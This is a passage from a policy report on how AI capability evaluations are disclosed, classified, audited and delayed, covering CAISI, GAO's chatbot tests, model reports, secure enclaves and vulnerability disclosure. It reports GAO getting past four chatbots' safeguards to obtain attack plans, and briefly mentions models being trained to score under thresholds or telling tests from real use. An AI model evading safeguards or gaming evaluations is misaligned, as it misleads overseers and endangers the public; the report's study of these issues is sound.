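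Withholding all seven pages of the framework is much harder to justify. The president's order had already disclosed the 30-day review and the early access for partners. An attacker would gain little from knowing which office makes a decision or whether a company can appeal. Officials could redact the security arrangements and publish the rest, explaining each redaction as California requires developers to do.

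### What CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI published three assessments of Chinese models after the June order, as well as new guidance, according to NIST's list of its work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, is therefore too broad in stating that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research".

| Type of publication | Before the halt | After the halt |
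|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | DeepSeek's models, in September 2025 and May 2026 | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Assessments of American models | A joint test with the UK institute in late 2024 | None listed |
| American models' scores, given for comparison | In the DeepSeek reports | In the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports |
| Guidance on methods | Several documents, including one on statistics | Guides to handling incidents and measuring uplift |

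Later in the story, the Associated Press describes the halt more narrowly, as affecting reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. This fits the list if the systems were American. The draft guide to measuring uplift came out on 24 November, after the story, but two of the three assessments of Chinese models came out in July, so timing cannot explain all three.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared first. It is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July, a little over five weeks after the reported halt. Its appendix also gives cyber scores for three American models. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI had tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off. The report also charts the cyber capabilities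 of American and Chinese models over time, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a similar chart in the Kimi K3 report.

The halt did not cover every evaluation result for American models. The government ordered a classified process for measuring cyber capability in June, and in July one of its own offices published cyber scores for leading American models. Those scores came from public tests and were mostly for models already on sale. The classified results may be far more sensitive.

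CAISI also published very little about American models before June. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but the last report on NIST's list devoted to an American model dates from late 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public transparency. The halt therefore mostly made an existing practice mandatory. It may matter more for reports CAISI would have written about the models it began receiving under its newer agreements.

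The remaining reports give the public a lopsided picture. For example, a hospital can read that GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks in developing cyber attacks, but it will find no comparable report on the latest model from an American company. UK AISI, by contrast, continued to publish cyber results that summer, along with an account of its own testing accident.

Officials have not publicly explained why the assessments of Chinese models resumed. They may have exempted them from the start, or approved them one at a time. The reported reason for the pause was to put the order into effect. The order's main deadlines passed on 1 August, but no report on an American model has followed.

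In the same story, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that CAISI could now alter or tone down its findings to suit the White House or the AI industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both former officials were anonymous, so the evidence for the arrangement is thin, and nobody has produced a finding that CAISI changed under pressure. But CAISI is poorly placed to resist pressure because it has no permanent director, and the head of NIST is filling in.

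### Reasons to classify

The results of a cyber evaluation can include working attacks on real software and the prompts that produced them. Foreign intelligence services read what American agencies publish and have the staff and computers to use it. An agreement between a company and a testing institute gives weaker protection than classification, because someone who breaks it usually risks being sued or fired rather than imprisoned.

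The NSA can also build better tests if it keeps them secret. It spies on foreign hackers, so it knows which methods they use and which defences still stop them. Tasks based on this knowledge would measure whether a model could help real adversaries overcome the obstacles they face. Publishing the tasks would reveal what the NSA had learned, and perhaps how.

Another argument for secrecy is that a developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model could train a model to score just below it. But each developer has to find out whether its own model is covered, and after several models it could guess roughly where the threshold is. Secrecy would then mainly keep the threshold from newcomers and outside researchers.

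The case for classifying overall scores is weaker. They might help a foreign intelligence service decide which model to steal, but developers already advertise their best models' abilities, often including results on cyber tests. CAISI's July reports have caused no known harm, although a theft they encouraged might never become public.

An agency can also keep a test private without classifying it. CAISI used several private tests on GLM-5.2, including one that contained sensitive biology questions. It published the models' results but not the questions, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test. CAISI's staff could still discuss the results with an engineer who had no clearance.

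### Objections and replies

Senator Budd's objection to the halt carries more weight because he supports a large role for the NSA. In his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, he argued that open findings help other researchers build on CAISI's work. He praised its DeepSeek reports for warning businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks later, so the White House has in effect allowed the part of CAISI's publishing that embarrasses Chinese companies. No public evidence links the report's release to Budd's letter.

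The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Outsiders cannot catch mistakes. A badly built test could miss a dangerous model or hold up a harmless one, and the public would hear nothing in either case.

It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't take money from the companies whose models they would judge. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. This addresses the worry about secrecy quite well, because the checkers could read everything, but it does less to make the checks independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centres that the proposal names, and the NSA sponsors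 one of them, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

The NSA also has conflicting duties. It helps defend American networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones, which is easier when flaws are left unpatched. For years it secretly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Although its tool for doing so was classified, a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. Earlier disclosure would have given those hospitals more time to install the patch.

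The government has a formal process for deciding when to tell a software maker about a flaw, and the order directs agencies to coordinate repairs through GOLD EAGLE. Both make a repeat less likely. But Protect Democracy's document request included GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, and the government's index lists no such record.

The Congressional Research Service also worries that sensitive details about models and cyber threats will accumulate in federal systems and attract attackers. Classified networks are generally harder to break into than ordinary ones, but they have a much worse record of stopping leaks by insiders such as Snowden and Teixeira.

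Other critics are more concerned about the unpublished rules than about classified results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling", because the rules are secret and voluntary. A company that has not read them can hardly decide whether to take part. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

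Some smaller companies attended the August meeting, and developers of open models have less need to see rules that exempt them. Small developers of closed models who were not invited therefore have the strongest complaint about unequal access. They may have to plan a product launch around a review whose terms their larger rivals already know. No public evidence shows that officials have corruptly used the framework to favour a company, though outsiders would find this hard to detect.

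### Biology under the general rules

The order's benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities. A finding that a model helps beginners grow a virus falls outside it, but officials could still classify the finding under the general rules, which list weapons of mass destruction. The halt to CAISI's reports could also affect biological results. Gizmodo reported that the halt came amid concern about models helping with biological weapons as well as cyber attacks.

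CAISI has published a little about biology since then. In its July report, it found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test could not show whether they would help anyone. NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift suggests that the methods, at least, will remain public.

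Classifying biological findings would probably harm defence more than classifying cyber findings. A software maker can work from an unclassified description of the flaw. Most of the DNA companies, university virologists and local health departments that could act on a biological finding have no clearances, and they would often need some explanation, as the staff at Oak Ridge did. But nobody can patch a virus, so instructions for making one stay dangerous much longer than an attack on a repaired program.

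Officials could address both problems by classifying very little of a biological file. In the hypothetical trial with 200 beginners, there is a case for classifying the transcripts and perhaps the full threat model. Classifying the success rates and sample size as well would stop scientists from checking the result while hiding almost nothing an attacker could use.

### Documented and predicted effects

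| Effect | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack details stay away from foreign governments | Predicted | No public example of a theft or leak that classification prevented |
| The NSA's intelligence makes the tests better | Predicted | No public information about the tests |
| Closer ties to the White House bring CAISI more money | Predicted | No reported increase |
| Companies, researchers and allies outside the process do not know its rules | Documented | The government has withheld the whole framework |
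| The public learns less about American models | Partly documented | No report listed since June, but very few before |
| Mistakes in the NSA's assessments go uncorrected | Predicted | No known mistake |
| Political pressure changes CAISI's findings | Predicted | No known case |

The documented effects of classification are all drawbacks, but the public record is likely to miss its benefits. A company that can't read the framework can complain publicly, while a foreign spy's failure to get an attack method leaves no public trace. Even if the NSA knew of such a failure, it would have good reason not to describe it.

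Secrecy would hide the NSA's failures as well as the benefits, so the government should not expect outsiders to take the benefits on trust. Auditors with clearances could look for both. The Defense Department's inspector general published an audit of the NSA's security controls after Snowden's leak. A similar audit of the AI tests could report how many models the NSA had assessed, how often it gave developers the results, and how long developers waited for a version their engineers could read.

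## Access for outside researchers, auditors and the public

Most people learn about a model's dangerous capabilities from the model report, or system card, that the developer publishes with the model. These reports have mattered more in the United States since June 2026, when officials told CAISI to pause its own reports. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, but the developers still choose most of the details.

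### What developers publish

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined the biorisk testing that eight developers had described in their latest model reports. Ho and Berg wrote it for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

| Developer | Published biological evaluations | Rough share that were benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten, for Claude Opus 4 | 40% |
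| OpenAI | Four, for o3 and o4-mini | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Less comprehensive than OpenAI's, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% |
| Meta | Less comprehensive than OpenAI's, for Llama 4 | Not given |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek | None that Ho and Berg knew of | None |

Benchmarks were the only results that outsiders could interpret clearly, because developers or researchers had usually published example questions. A low score is good evidence that a model would be little help to an attacker. But models already had near-perfect scores on most public benchmarks, and a high score may mean only that a model is good at answering exam questions.

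The other evaluations were often too vague to judge. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one danger threshold at five times that score. This puts the threshold at 125%, which makes sense only if scores can go above 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the maximum score.

Ho and Berg accepted that companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. But they doubted that safety explained every omission, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing the maximum score on a test. A developer may also prefer not to find or report a worrying result, since it would bring extra work and delay.

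They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the company's tests could not rule out that the model would seriously help an amateur. Weak evidence can justify a precaution, but a developer needs stronger evidence to tell the public that a model is safe without added safeguards.

Their count is now about 18 months old, and reporting has improved in some ways. For example, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with several leading models in 2026 list weaknesses that UK AISI found, so readers no longer depend entirely on the developer's own tests.

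### A standard for model reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of what developers should publish about chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The checklist has six parts, and the last column of the table gives an example of what each part could reveal.

| Part | What the developer should publish | What a reader might discover |
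|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, the score that would rule a danger in or out, and an example question with the model's answer | The company chose its threshold after seeing the score |
| Test construction | The number and type of questions, who graded the answers and how far graders agreed | The score depends on a few questions or careless grading |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on and the techniques testers used | The model scored badly because it refused to answer |
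| Model performance | Typical and best scores, margins of error and results under other conditions | The company ran the test once and got a lucky result |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group was and how well they did, or why there was none | The "experts" came from another field |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, a forecast, the time staff had to study the results, and any disagreements | Staff had two days to read the results, and some objected |

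Some of these problems have come up in real reports. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies that tested only models with safeguards in place, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI changed the multiple-choice questions in a public benchmark of laboratory protocols to open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the score with other companies' scores without knowing exactly what had changed.

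Very little on the checklist would help an attacker. Knowing the level of agreement between graders, for example, does not help anyone make a weapon. The likely exceptions are the example question, the full threat model and the elicitation techniques. If a detail is hazardous, McCaslin and colleagues would have the developer leave it out of the model report, give it to an independent body such as a government testing institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

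Readers would learn a great deal from such a statement if the institute had used the elicitation details to reproduce the score, but almost nothing if it had only received them. An American developer might have to ask UK AISI for the statement, since it is unclear whether CAISI could currently publish one.

Outsiders can use the checklist to grade a model report, and McCaslin and colleagues demonstrate this on a made-up example. The grade covers only how well a developer described its testing, so a developer that ran a poor test and described it honestly could get full marks.

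Reflection's report on its Beam model, from the second half of 2026, shows why disclosing trial details matters. The main checklist does not cover uplift trials, but many of its questions apply to them. Reflection disclosed its trial's small size and the outlier in its data, so readers could see that the data did not fully support its conclusion about novices. Anthropic had not published the scoring rubric for its trial, so Ho and Berg could not judge that trial nearly as well.

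Reflection's openness made the company easier to criticise. Other companies may notice this and publish less, which is a good reason to ask every developer for the same details.

### Whether publishing capabilities does more good than harm

Some people in AI safety think even accurate results can do harm by encouraging companies to build more powerful models sooner. Paul Christiano, who had helped start the testing group ARC Evals, argued against this view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wanted evaluators to publish their tasks and results and discuss models' strengths and weaknesses. He would even include small improvements in the design of AI agents if evaluators could not easily separate them from the results.

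Christiano argued that the greatest danger in the next few years was that AI would take people by surprise. A developer that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Governments respond largely to what models can do, so they will act late if they don't know what that is. Even a careful company can make mistakes, for example by assuming that its model can't tell a test from real use.

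Christiano accepted that publishing results could speed up AI progress, but thought the harm was smaller than it looked. He guessed that if publication brought progress forward by one day, progress would later slow by about half a day, because companies would already have made the easy improvements and would find it harder to keep raising their spending. He also thought a day of preparation would be worth at least twice as much later, when researchers could study more dangerous models and governments would be paying more attention. On these figures, society loses one day now and gains the equivalent of 0.5 × 2 = 1 day later, so it breaks even. He considered a later slowdown of anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days plausible, which would give a result between a loss of 1 day and a gain of 0.8.

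People who build models already know the models' abilities well, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He said his post was not a complete argument. He also had a stake in the question, because he had supported ARC Evals partly because he believed such information was valuable.

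His estimate does not cover misuse, because the post is mainly about the risk of AI systems escaping human control. For biological attacks, one of his best arguments supports the opposite conclusion. Developers learn little from a published result because they are insiders, but a would-be attacker is usually an outsider and may learn as much from it as a legislator does.

The best-known evidence for restraint in sharing comes from al-Qaeda. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote in a memo that he and his colleagues had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A journalist found the memo on a computer in Kabul after the American invasion. Al-Qaeda later set up a laboratory and looked for anthrax, though it apparently never produced a working weapon.

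The memo shows that attention hazards are real, but a general warning about AI and biology would add little risk today because companies, governments and newspapers have repeated it for years. A report that named an overlooked pathogen or a surprisingly easy step would be much more dangerous, even if it contained no instructions.

Christiano's case for sharing is strong for overall scores and limitations, which governments need in order to prepare, but much weaker for transcripts of biological tests. When ARC Evals published some of its work on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano thought ARC Evals should eventually share much more of that material, but he was mostly thinking of general abilities, such as completing long tasks.

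### GAO's test of four chatbots

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), rather than CAISI, gave the American public the results of a government test of American chatbots. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had requested it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO randomly assigned each chatbot one of two tasks, planning a bombing or planning an attack on the electrical grid, and ran the test once on each.

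All four chatbots produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got round them with common techniques. Its staff then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and GAO concluded that the plans were feasible. The information in them was not new, but GAO said the chatbots had put it together in hours rather than weeks or months.

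According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies objected that GAO had no control group using a search engine. This seriously weakens the claim about time, which is a claim about uplift. To support it, GAO would have needed to time people planning the same attacks without a chatbot. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also said that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company treats as lower risk.

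Neither objection weakens the finding about safeguards much. If GAO's methods worked only half the time, it would have had a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding four times in a row. But a single test of each chatbot is not enough to tell which company's safeguards are better.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO redacted specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse. GAO also declined to say how it had got past the safeguards or which chatbot had produced which plan, labelling the chatbots Platforms A to D instead.

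Publishing the companies' names would have been of limited use to the public. GAO had chosen the tasks at random and run each test only once, so readers would probably have drawn false comparisons between the companies. Without the names, though, readers can't check whether a particular company has fixed its problem. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring. GAO could repeat the test and publish how many of the four still fail, without naming the companies or revealing its techniques.

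GAO removed most of what would work as instructions from its public summary, but left in the general method of each attack and the kinds of places the chatbots had suggested as targets. These details could give someone an idea for an attack, and legislators hardly needed the targets to understand that the safeguards had failed.

GAO shared its findings with the companies if they asked. This rule is strange because only the companies can fix the weakness, and a company that didn't ask might never learn how GAO got past its safeguards. GAO could have sent each company its own results as soon as the tests ended.

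### The bird flu papers

Scientists and officials once tried to publish a dangerous biological finding without its methods, while giving the full version to people who needed it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people.

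The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for both projects. When Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read them. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise the journals. The editors took the advice seriously, but they wanted the government to set up a way for scientists who genuinely needed the missing details to get them.

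Officials started to design such a system but never got it working. Somebody would have had to hold the details, decide who qualified to see them and stop recipients from passing them on. Flu researchers and health officials in many countries, especially those where H5N1 was infecting poultry, had among the best reasons to see the details, so the list of recipients would have been long. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought flu researchers, officials and journal editors together in Geneva. The group concluded that nobody could set up a workable system quickly, and most of its members favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

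American law made the problem harder. The research was unclassified, so an agency that held the withheld pages might have had to release them under the Freedom of Information Act. Export-control law exempts openly published research, but it might not have exempted these pages, so sending them to a laboratory abroad could have required a licence.

The board met again at the end of March and read revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Early news reports had led many people to believe that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died of it, and Fouchier had made clear that they did not. The board also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour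 publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

The new evidence may have justified the reversal by itself. But without an access system, the board was in practice choosing between publishing everything and holding the papers back, so nobody learned whether its first recommendation would have worked. The board also recommended redaction late, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

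AI companies can avoid the main mistake by deciding, before they have a dangerous result, who qualifies for access, who holds the file and which countries' laws apply. Microsoft's team did this for its redesigned toxins and had a system for handling requests in place by the time its paper came out in 2025. Its task was also easier, because the DNA companies that needed the fix were a smaller and better-defined group than the world's flu laboratories.

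### Outside evaluators under contract

A company can also let a few outsiders examine material it will not publish. It can do this in several ways, which differ in who pays and who controls what the public hears.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may publish | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator under contract | The developer, or the evaluator's own funders | The evaluator, sometimes only with the developer's approval | Who ran the test and what they concluded |
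| An auditor under the White House accord | The company that hires the auditor | No public rule so far | Very little, unless companies publish the auditors' findings |
| A test on a sealed computer | The organisations taking part | Whatever they agree beforehand | Possibly that the agreed program ran, but not whether its questions were good |
| Questions to a private dataset | Usually the data's owner, the researcher's funders or both | The researcher, within terms set by the owner | The questions and answers, if the researcher publishes them |

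An evaluator paid by the developer has an obvious reason to avoid upsetting it. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits from them. It still depends on their permission. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it got more information than usual about the model, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers at least knew that OpenAI could have removed something.

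A better contract would list the kinds of detail the developer may remove, such as prompts that defeat a filter, and leave the conclusions to the evaluator. It could also let the evaluator say publicly that it disagreed with a removal. Both sides should agree on these terms before the test, when neither knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, argues that current methods protect evaluators' private information particularly badly. An evaluator that sends its questions to a company's model generally has to trust the company not to keep them. A company that kept them could train its next model to do well on that test without making it any safer.

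### The auditors that six companies promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a safety accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) cites a report that calls the accord nonbinding, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation and the president's anger.

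According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies and the administration agreed in early December that the companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December, with deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January. None of these deadlines covers publishing what the auditors find. The companies will also hire auditors about a month before they finish the standards the auditors could check them against.

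Unlike an evaluator, who tests the model, an auditor checks whether the company did what it said it had done. An auditor who read the full evaluation file could confirm that the public summary matched it, without repeating a dangerous experiment or publishing any prompts. This would address one of the main worries about redaction.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. It is a good question, although her company sells AI audits and could gain from rules that kept out less qualified competitors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and banned those auditors from selling many other services to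 the companies they audit.

Financial auditors publish a signed opinion while keeping their working papers private. AI auditors could do the same. In a short public statement, they could name the evaluations they examined, say whether the company's summary described them accurately, and list anything the company refused to show them. Investors can sue over a misleading financial audit, but it is unclear what a member of the public could do about a misleading audit of an AI model.

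### Testing a model without seeing it

In some tests, the evaluator and the developer can both keep their secrets by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the person who runs the machine. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions. Before either side releases its key, the hardware produces a signed record of the program it is running, so both can check that it is the one they agreed on. The program then gives the questions to the model and sends out only the results both sides have approved.

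OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this kind of work, used a set of biology questions held by UK AISI. Anthropic supplied an openly available model in place of its own, so the trial tested the technology without risking a valuable model.

In August 2026, Google piloted a double-blind evaluation of a Gemini Flash Lite model with OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and two other organisations (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the test questions. Hiding the questions mainly keeps them out of training data, but it could also let a security agency test a model without revealing what it knows about attackers.

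The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, because the enclave was part of Google's cloud service. The test also used a Flash Lite model, built to be fast and cheap, rather than Google's most capable model. In tests for dangerous capabilities, an enclave that released only scores would make results harder to interpret, because evaluators often need to read a model's answers to tell whether it refused to help or did not know how.

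### Asking questions of a private dataset

Researchers can check some results without receiving the data behind them. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* (2025) explains how this works with its PySyft software. A researcher sends the data's owner a question, usually as a small program. The owner reviews and approves it, the software runs it, and the researcher receives only the answer. In 2023, outside researchers used this approach to study how recommendations on the video site Dailymotion affected people. The paper reports that they analyzed records of the videos the site had shown without seeing the records themselves.

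CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March 2026. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes the agreement's purpose as finding ways to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. Its examples of future uses are about measuring workplace productivity gains, so CAISI may not try these methods on biological or cyber results for some time. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner. NIST did not announce who may publish the results, and it has not reported any.

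This kind of access would suit a trial like Reflection's well. An outside statistician could ask for the difference between the two groups with the outlier removed and get one number and its margin of error, and Reflection would not have to hand over any participant's attack plan.

But the owner has to watch for combinations of questions. In the invented trial with 200 beginners, a researcher could ask how many people with the model succeeded, and then how many succeeded not counting participant 17. The difference between the answers would reveal that person's result. Asking for the success rate at each step would be worse, because the answers would reveal scores the developer had restricted. Owners can limit the number of questions or add a little random error to each answer, but both make the research less precise.

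Transcripts are a harder case because a program can count a model's refusals but cannot easily determine whether an expert would have found an answer useful. Someone with the right training still has to read the transcripts, and will need a contract to do so.

The owner can also refuse a question because the answer would be embarrassing. Outsiders would have some protection if the software kept a public count of refusals, with the owner's reason for each. If a company refused to let anyone recalculate its result without the outlier, readers could see the refusal and judge the reason given.

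## Delaying disclosure and ending restrictions

A company that restricts part of an evaluation file must also decide how long to restrict it. People who find software flaws have dealt with this problem for decades, and many now follow a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

### Report, deadline, fix, publication

Someone who finds a flaw in software reports it privately to the maintainer, with enough detail to reproduce it, and sets a date for publication. The maintainer confirms the flaw, writes a fix and releases it. The finder waits while users install the fix, then publishes the technical details so that other people can check the fix and learn from the mistake. If the maintainer misses the deadline, the finder normally publishes anyway.

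CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of software flaws between finders and software makers, publishes each flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows a different date in unusual cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix before it publishes the details. Under its *90+30 policy*, if the maker releases a fix on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes then, unless the maker can promise one within 14 more days. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

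Google's researchers had previously let software makers choose the disclosure date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months under that approach, and some never came. Of 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14 days. The team published the remaining 60 unfixed. It has extended a deadline only ten times. The longest case was Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in processor chips, which took 216 days.

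Since July 2025 the team has also announced each report within about a week. The announcement names the maker, the product and the deadline but doesn't describe the flaw (Willis, 2025). Other companies that build on the product then know a fix is coming. The attention hazard is small, because attackers already assume that any complicated program has flaws.

AI may make these periods too long. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is fairly safe only if nobody else is likely to find it in that time, and AI models have made flaws much easier to find. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest.

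### Effects on patching and attacks

Deadlines seem to make software companies fix flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that once a flaw was public, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. A 2006 version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, estimated that immediate disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. The data are therefore at least 20 years old, and software companies' practices have changed a great deal since.

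Publication can also help attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a software maker fixed a flaw the public hadn't known about, then gradually declined. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so a fix reveals much about the flaw. When the flaw was already public, a fix reduced attacks.

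*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that finders published in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect was stronger when finders were reporting many flaws at once. This is worrying because the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, according to *SoK*, a review of ten years of public records by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026). The review found no noticeable change so far in how long makers take to fix a flaw or how soon attacks follow disclosure.

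The evidence supports a firm deadline for the maker, followed by a pause before the finder publishes the details. It gives less guidance on how long the pause should be. Large organisations can take more than six months to install a fix on 90% of their machines, so a 30-day pause leaves many machines exposed.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Project Zero generally refuses to tell anyone except the maker about a flaw, because it has seen wider sharing cause leaks and slow down fixes. Microsoft, by contrast, has since 2008 used its Active Protections Program (MAPP) to give security companies details of flaws shortly before the monthly fixes come out. An antivirus company can then start blocking attacks before its customers have installed the fixes.

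Microsoft now sorts its partners into four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the fixes | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies that have to report flaws to someone else, such as their government |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced companies that share data about attacks |
| Validate | Not stated | Invited companies that test Microsoft's guidance |

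Partners sign a nondisclosure agreement, may not make attack tools, and must use the information to build their own protections. They report after 10 days on how useful the information was and after 30 days on what they protected. Microsoft can therefore tell whether partners acted on its warnings, while the public cannot tell whether anyone acts on information exchanged through the FMF.

Partners have not always kept these agreements. Wee, a director at Microsoft, announced that the company had removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 after an investigation into leaked MAPP data found that the firm had broken its agreement. Claims Journal (2025) reports that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign.

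The most damaging suspected leak came before the July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Hackers used flaws in SharePoint to break into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. According to teiss, Microsoft told MAPP partners about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Microsoft released its first fix on 8 July, according to ProPublica.

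Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers, thought a MAPP member was the most likely source (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*). The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. Childs's organisation had known about the flaws since May, when a researcher demonstrated them at a contest it runs, and the attackers could have found them independently. Microsoft said it had several theories but has not publicly confirmed any.

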